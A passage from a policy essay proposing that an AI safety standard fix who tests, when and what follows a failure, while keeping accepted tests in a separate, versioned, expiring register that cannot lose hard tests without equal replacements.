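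It would be better to separate the parts of a standard that should last from those that will not than to wait for a perfect testing method. There may never be one, and companies would choose their own tests in the meantime. The standard could specify who must test, when, and what must happen after a bad result, while a separate list could contain the accepted tests, each with an expiry date. Something like this is possible under ISO and IEC rules, which allow an outside authority to keep a register that a standard refers to. In the EU, the Commission might still need to review changes to the list, and its review of EN 18286 took about three months.

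Frequent changes to the tests would make certificates harder to compare, because a pass in 2026 and a pass in 2027 could mean different things. Running the old and new tests side by side for one round would show how their scores relate, and printing the test version on the certificate would let buyers see which test a product had passed.

Whoever kept the list could also weaken it. As their models grew more capable, several AI companies dropped their promises to pause, and a list that developers controlled could lose its hardest tests in the same way. Requiring each test to stay on the list until an equally demanding one replaces it would prevent the most obvious abuse.
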